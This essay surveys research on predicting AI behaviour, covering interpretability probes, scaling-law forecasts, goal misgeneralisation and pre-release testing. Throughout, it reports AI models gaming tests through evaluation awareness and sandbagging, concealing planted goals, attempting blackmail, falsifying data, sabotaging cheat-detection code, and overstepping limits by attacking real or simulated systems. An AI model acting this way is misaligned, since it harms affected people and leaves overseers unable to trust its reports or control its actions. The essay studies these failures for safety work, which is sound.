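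Gurnee and colleagues made one prediction about training. If a model reasons with concepts it might voice, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on such reflections. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where it had to report on software bugs that an agent had faked. Removing the new ethical concepts from its activations brought the score back to 0.22. The researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not its size.

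A fair test of prediction would require researchers to fix their method and write down their forecasts before anyone ran the model on new tasks. Their forecasts would have to be more accurate than those of forecasters who had only the model's past behaviour and written reasoning. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, which matter most when misbehaviour is rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. About 65% of its flags would be correct if 200 of 10,000 actions were harmful, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only one were.

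Amodei describes an experiment that came closer to this standard. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, and they were diagnosing it rather than predicting what the model would do in a new situation.

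The lens has also detected a planted goal. Researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the system that rewarded it and to hide this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the model's workspace even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and found neither word in a comparison model. This is encouraging evidence on the problem that worries Byrnes most, because the goal was visible even when the model had no reason to act on it. However, the team knew which words to look for because they already knew the goal. A goal that developed by accident during RL might not leave such an obvious trace.

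### What Anthropic found before release

Interpretability changed the result of a safety check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model scored a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The score was misleading because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

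Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the blackmail scenario. When they removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The increase shows that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. It doesn't measure how often the released model would misbehave, because that model still has those concepts.

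Anthropic used interpretability more widely for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it published in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the card, lists features that Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder, including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, from the same guide, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to examine the model before staff could use it in tools that let it act on its own.

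Behavioural tests had already shown that Mythos Preview could be reckless. When someone asked it to stop one evaluation, for example, it shut down all of them. Its activations provided evidence about why it did such things. Features for breaking rules and concealment were often active while it was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. That makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Clearer instructions might help a model that has misread a rule, but they would do little for one that represents the rule correctly and breaks it anyway.

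An active concealment feature doesn't prove that the model intends to conceal something. The word "murder" also appeared in the lens without a murder following. Anthropic found no coherent hidden goal in Mythos Preview, though it thought the remaining risks were not negligible. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, according to Anthropic's card as quoted on the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*. The transcripts alone would have understated how often this happened.

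Anthropic could not always fix the problems it found. In June 2026, it reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were out of bounds.

### How reliable could it become?

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, which would probably reveal many faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thinks behaviour is poor evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. In April 2025 he said that Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on the scan reliably diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He was encouraged by the field's rapid progress, since a year earlier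 nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its circuits, but he worried that AI might advance faster than interpretability.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. Sparse autoencoders miss things and make errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model computes to check their explanations against. A model also seems to have a long tail of odd rules and special cases alongside its tidy mechanisms. To show that a model contains no deception, researchers would need to know that they hadn't overlooked it among these.

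Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either interpretability or tests of behaviour can achieve this, so he recommends using both, in the hope that each catches some of what the other misses. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries that people can't foresee.

One commenter on the essay suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied. A third gave Amodei's side some support by noting that companies put far more effort into making a real chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. A real chatbot's activations may therefore be a more accurate guide to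 the model than its words.

Later in 2025, Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. Mostly they didn't. The team concluded that it had been improving technical scores without knowing whether the scores meant anything. It now tests methods on concrete tasks, such as stopping a model from recognising a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that a simple intervention had worked better than complex methods on Sonnet 4.5. One critic of the new approach objected that people who choose research for its foreseeable benefits will miss the most important discoveries.

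Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. A method that caught nine problems in ten would detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, but would still be far too unreliable for Nanda to depend on. The work on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview supports Amodei's view that looking inside a model can reveal problems that its behaviour hides. Nanda looks right so far about reliability. Even Gurnee and colleagues, whose lens needs little enough compute to run on a large scale, decline to claim that monitoring the workspace would be sufficient.

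### Concepts that people have no word for

People or AI systems label features in human language, and the J-lens can list only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Even a familiar concept like "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in material that a model will read, appears in the lens as two separate words. In some places the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise.

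A plausible label can be worse than no label. Suppose an agent that trades electricity has discovered a pattern in demand, wind and its rivals' bids that no human trader has noticed. The pattern usually occurs on cold evenings, so a researcher labels the feature that represents it "cold weather". The label fits nearly all the examples, but when the pattern occurs on a warm evening, the researcher's forecast of the agent's behavior is wrong.

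John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words for concepts they don't yet share. They taught language models one new word that controlled the length of answers and another that made answers more varied, and the models responded to both as intended. This shows that people can add words to a model's vocabulary, but not that they can learn concepts from the model, because people already understood length and variety. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves are better evidence of such learning, though they learned from examples rather than words.

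The problem may be worse for systems that learn entirely from experience. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the workspace is made of words because a language model mostly takes in words and can act only by producing them. They expect that a model that generates images might develop a partly visual workspace. If so, for a system that had never learned a human language, the lens would list possible actions instead of words, and people would have to work out what those actions had in common.

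### What would settle it

Independent testers could take several leading models trained heavily with RL and give each to two groups of auditors with equal time and money. One group would see only the model's behaviour and written reasoning, while the other could also examine its activations. Some models would have hidden goals that the testers had planted, some would have faults that arose by accident in training, and some would have no known fault. Both groups would predict how each model would act in situations new to it, and the testers would then run it in those situations.

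Interpretability would be improving prediction if the second group forecast harmful actions much more accurately without raising more false alarms, even for models whose written reasoning looked harmless. If several such trials found no difference, interpretability would still be useful for explaining failures, but developers would have no good reason to rely on it to predict them.

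## Whether developers can forecast what training will produce

Reading a model's reasoning or activations helps only after the model exists, but developers would like to know what a large training run will produce before they start it. Some forecasts are very good, mostly those of averages over many predictions or games. Forecasts of particular abilities are less accurate, and forecasts of how a system will tend to behave are the least accurate.

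### Forecasting the loss

In pretraining, the *loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the same quantity as the log-perplexity that Pachocki proposes to limit. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small training runs, for how such a measure changes as the runs get bigger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the one that the company used for GPT-4:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

$C$ is the compute, meaning the number of calculations used in training, and $L$ is the final loss. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. $a$ sets how far a small run's loss is above $c$, and $b$, which is negative, sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases.

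OpenAI did not publish its values, so this example uses invented ones: $a=2$, $b=-0.1$ and $c=1$, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. Runs of size 1, 10 and 100 end with losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. For a run of size 1,000,000, 10,000 times the size of the largest of these, the law predicts a loss of $2\times 10^{-0.6}+1\approx 1.50$.

A forecast can go wrong if the forecaster chooses the wrong formula. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a simpler law that omits the final constant, so it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, and warns that the form of the law can depend on the range of compute. Suppose a forecaster fits this simpler law to the smallest and largest of the three invented runs. It gives 2.60 for the middle run, which is nearly right, but 1.29 for the huge one. The two formulas fit the small runs almost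 equally well, yet their forecasts for the huge run are far apart.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, which was not in the training data, by fitting a scaling law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

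### Forecasting the reward

RL is less convenient. A language model in pretraining learns from a fixed body of text, whereas an RL system's experience changes as the system does. Its reward may also have a ceiling, such as solving every problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

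$R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and $A$ is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and about 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

They fitted this to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and the run followed the curve closely up to 100,000. This is a good result, but they extrapolated by only a factor of 2, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling depended on small technical choices too. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted $A$ from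 0.52 to 0.61, so a curve fitted to one training recipe may not hold for another.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. Forecasts held up well on mathematics but were unreliable on coding and planning.

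Scaling laws can also help developers decide how to allocate compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a law fitted to two smaller models to plan a larger model's training run, which had four times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The resulting allocation beat the alternatives by 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points.

All of these models began with human writing. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, come closer to experience-trained systems, because their agents learned two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, from reward alone. The average score in a game was hard to extrapolate, so they used a version of Elo in which two agents play the same levels separately and the higher score wins each one. For Starpilot, the fitted law was

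$$\text{Elo}=240.97\,\log_{10}C-3186$$

At $C=10^{19}$, 100 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, this gives about 1,392. The real agents reached 1,312, so the forecast was 80 points too high. An agent as strong as the forecast would beat the real one on about 61% of levels. The forecast for Craftax was too high by almost the same amount.

Elo probably extrapolates better than raw game scores because a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale, while ten extra points in a game may be easy to gain early on and nearly impossible later. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same property to judge how well agents use extra computing time. If one player keeps the best of ten independent attempts and an equally skilled rival makes a single attempt, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first player therefore has odds of ten to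 one, so making ten times as many attempts is worth exactly 400 points on any task.

Even a good Elo forecast leaves out what the agent will do to earn its rating. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues noticed that a larger network did better than a smaller one at a low budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again beyond it. They suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon, and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to. If so, extrapolating from the early fighting would have given a wrong forecast of the agents' later behaviour. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law could cover every RL environment.

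### Why particular abilities are harder

The loss is an average over every token, so a large gain in an important ability can barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard multiplication, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. Its average loss falls by only $\ln(90)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00045. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ greatly at multiplication. Pachocki faces this problem when he names the perplexity at which he expects major new capabilities but can't say what they will be.

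The way a test is marked can make steady progress look sudden. This can happen when an answer has ten digits, the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, and the marker accepts only a perfect answer.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect ten-digit answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think that the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

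In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They listed dozens of examples. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these sudden jumps in performance came from how answers were scored, and showed that some became smooth curves when they gave partial credit. This is a good point, but it helps forecasters only if they find the right smooth measure before the jump. The jump can also still matter in practice, because a program that is 90% correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work.

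OpenAI forecast one ability of GPT-4 fairly well by choosing a smooth measure, the average logarithm of the model's success rate on short programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, leaving out the 15 hardest problems and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the ones developers would most like to be warned about.

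Trends can also reverse. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a gamble was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI concluded that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

With RL, it is also hard to predict what else will change when a model improves at its training tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On some tasks, the trained model was more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues think RL mostly changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies, and their theory explains how this can help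 with one task and hurt another. To make forecasts with this theory, a developer would need to know which strategies each new task requires.

### How forecasts of general progress have done

METR tries to measure progress across many tasks with a single number, a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

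That seven-month trend greatly underestimated a later result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after that model, so the trend would have predicted a horizon of about $60\times 2^{9/7}\approx 146$ minutes. METR measured 320 minutes. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the forecast would still have been far too low. On the January figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

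Forecasts of time horizons are also becoming harder to check. METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks therefore can't show whether a forecast of, say, 50 hours came true.

Experts have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Anyone who schedules tests or safeguards around the date they expect AI to reach a certain level of ability may therefore have them ready too late.

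These are all forecasts of what a system will be able to do. Even if they were perfect, a developer would still need to know what the system would do with those abilities.

### A coin in the wrong place

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is a video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps from left to right past monsters and pits, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, and became very good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

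During training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions and the same reward, so the reward didn't determine which goal the agent learned. Someone who noticed that the coin never moved could have listed both goals in advance, but would have needed another reason to predict which one the agent would learn.

The agent's score could be misleading even in levels where the coin had been moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of these levels, which looks like partial success. But the coin was often in the agent's path, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins it could have collected, and its slightly higher score might only mean that it was better at staying alive.

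A surprisingly small change to training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. This is encouraging for developers who know what to vary. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position was the one obvious regularity. An agent trained for years on office work would have seen thousands of such regularities, and its developers would have to guess which ones it had mistaken for the goal.

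### When a narrow lesson spreads

A careful person could at least have named the wrong goal in CoinRun beforehand, but hardly anyone seems to have considered the result that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it has a security flaw. They expected the model to write insecure code, and it did. But when asked about unrelated subjects, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or encouraged users to hurt themselves. They named this *emergent misalignment*.

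It happened in about 20% of answers to a small set of selected questions, to which the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. But the rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, and a later replication using a Qwen model also found about 6%. Even 6% is far too high for a product used by millions of people.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to guess the results of experiments like this one, without revealing what had happened. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, the answers showed that the finding was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no theory that predicted it. He also called the survey small, so it shows that the result surprised the people they asked, but doesn't measure how well the whole field can forecast.

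*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), another follow-up, notes that the effect did not appear in one control, where the training examples framed the same sort of insecure code as educational, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. A plausible explanation is that a model that has read a great deal of human writing treats the examples as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be. People who secretly plant flaws are probably malicious in other ways too, unlike people who write flawed code for a computer security class.

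Betley and colleagues trained on examples, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do badly on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

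When the prompts during RL told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so a forecast based only on the reward would have missed the drop.

The idea that a model generalises from what its behaviour implies about its character explains the results with both the educational code and the added instruction. Developers can now use it to guess the direction of an effect, but they can't yet predict the size. The idea depends on pretraining. A system that had never learned from people would not understand the instruction and would have no human characters to imitate, so this effect might not occur. Any bad habits the system learned might still spread to new situations, but researchers would have to work out the pattern from scratch.

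### Consistent and random error

So far, a bad outcome has meant that a system learned the wrong thing. Systems also fail because they are erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind, using a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 13 every time. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all *bias*, or consistent error, and the second's is all *variance*, or random error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

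Researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same questions and programming tasks many times, usually at least 30. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. Because harder tasks take longer and could have explained this result, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were still more erratic, although they succeeded about as often as the short ones.

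Larger Qwen models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or more erratic, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it pursues a wrong goal. If so, a very capable system that sometimes does something senseless would be a more likely danger than Byrnes's planner.

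The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. The random share of error can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops by four fifths, but the random share rises from 20% to 50%. The measure can also count purposeful behaviour as random. If a model gives a malicious answer one time in five, like Betley's, and malicious answers score 1 and harmless ones 0, its average score is 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.04 and the variance 0.16, so 80% of the error counts as random, even if all the malicious answers have the same aim.

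Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more important limit, which is that they don't think the rewards behind the behaviour they tested were seriously wrong. Where a reward is wrong, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Byrnes's argument is about those cases, so the study has little bearing on it.

A developer can learn where a model will make consistent mistakes, but only how often it will make random ones, as with the two invoice systems described earlier. One test of a situation reveals a mistake that the model always makes there, while estimating the rate of a rare random mistake takes many tests. If a failure happens on average once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A system with that failure rate will fail about 1,000 times in a million similar tasks.

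Random error is also easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

### Forecasts written down in advance

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. Extending this practice to behaviour would test whether developers can foresee what training produces. Before each of several large RL runs, the developer and an independent group would record their predictions of how well the finished system would do at tasks that smaller versions always fail, and how often it would cheat, deceive its users or exceed its permissions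 in situations designed by outsiders and not included in training.

The simplest baseline for judging the written forecasts is the assumption that each new system will be like the last one. If the forecasts were clearly more accurate than this baseline in run after run, for behaviour as well as ability, developers would be able to predict what training will produce. If they were more accurate only for ability, developers would know roughly how powerful the next system would be, but would have to build it to find out how it behaves.

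## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Developers typically run hundreds or thousands of tests on a system before they release it, whereas a widely used language model answers billions of requests a day. So to predict how the system will behave in use, they have to extrapolate from a small sample, and that sample has to resemble real use.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 test tasks and never deletes a file it should have left alone. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ clean tests, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

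$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. For 1,000 clean tests, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. An agent that failed that often would wrongly delete files about 3,000 times in a million tasks. The tests can't distinguish that agent from one that never wrongly deletes files. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need three million clean tests.

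The rule assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will get in use. If all 1,000 tasks came from experienced programmers, the bound doesn't apply to requests from beginners.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts only failures, but a model that passed a test may have come close to failing it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

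They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts in a test might have a tiny elicitation probability, but the highest ones tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. To describe this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, then

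$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $a$ is negative, $k=-1/a$ and $C=e^{b/a}$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. $Q(n)$ is then the forecast for the worst prompt among $n$. In this invented example, $-\ln Q$ halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | $-\ln Q$ | Chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
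|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tried 100 prompts once each would almost certainly see no unwanted behaviour. If the developer instead measured the probability that each prompt elicits such behaviour, they could forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would elicit it more than a third of the time.

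Jones and colleagues checked the method with prompts asking Claude models for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their tests had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and their simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases across all settings, and in 86% when they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

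Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the instructions a company had given it. The average error was about 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where none of the test instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might act differently in a more open situation than its answers suggest.

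This method improves on counting failures, and developers can also use it to monitor whether a released model is getting closer to a failure. But Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and deployment prompts from the same source, so they studied only the effect of having more prompts. In actual use the prompts also change, because attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for a more capable one.

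### When the system recognises the test

A system may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently than it would in use. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails at its usual rate in the other 5%, its overall failure rate in tests would be 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. A developer who ran 100,000 tests could measure that rate very precisely, but it would still be one-twentieth of the rate in real tasks.

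Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model had reached the internet because of a configuration error and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet and would be attacking a real target, but later persuaded itself that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Only the newest model, an internal prototype, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

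The rate of three runs in 141,006, or about one in 47,000, isn't a good estimate of how likely these models were to attack a real target when they had the opportunity, because in most runs the opportunity presumably never arose. To learn what a model does with an opportunity, a developer has to create one in the test, and the model may recognise that it was planted.

Evaluation awareness was common in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to examine a nearly final version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

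Apollo thinks Astra's low rates of bad behaviour in its tests aren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time to test. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.015%.

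The 0.015% bound applies only to that particular simulated task, and Astra may behave differently in real research. Counting mentions of a test in the chain of thought also misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic has found such cases in its own models by examining their activations. Astra's written reasoning is shorter than its predecessors', so the count may miss more cases. On the other hand, a model that mentions a test may have behaved well for other reasons.

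Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He also suspects that it detected that it was being tested on dangerous biological knowledge and did worse than it could have, deliberately or not. If he is right, evaluation awareness is distorting measurements of what models can do as well as what they tend to do.

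### Replaying real work

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new one. Another language model simulated the software tools' responses, so nothing either model did could cause real damage. A monitor then rated each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means the model did something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

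Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73. A difference that large would be rare if the two models were equally likely to be flagged. Neither received a 4, the rating for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with up to about 55 such cases in a million similar tasks, even if the monitor would have caught every one.

OpenAI also measured the simulation's realism by showing an AI judge the real and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% that perfect realism would give. Still, Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, Sol in 2.8%, and the mixture of models that had done the original work in 0.76%. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol had shown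 such signs, which makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it had recognised the simulation.

This is probably the best kind of test described here, but it replays past conversations. Employees chose those tasks with earlier models in mind, and will presumably give Astra longer and harder ones. An earlier model had also handled each conversation up to the last turn, so Astra could not have taken it in a different direction before then. OpenAI regards the results mainly as a guide to how the model will behave when used within the company, because customers use it differently.

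### Two tests that rank the models differently

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the UK's AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity problems in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, were outside the task. To see what the model would attempt, AISI switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk.

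Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one. OpenAI had tested for much the same tendency by giving the models extremely hard security problems and planting an easier, off-limits target nearby, and it found the opposite.

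| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

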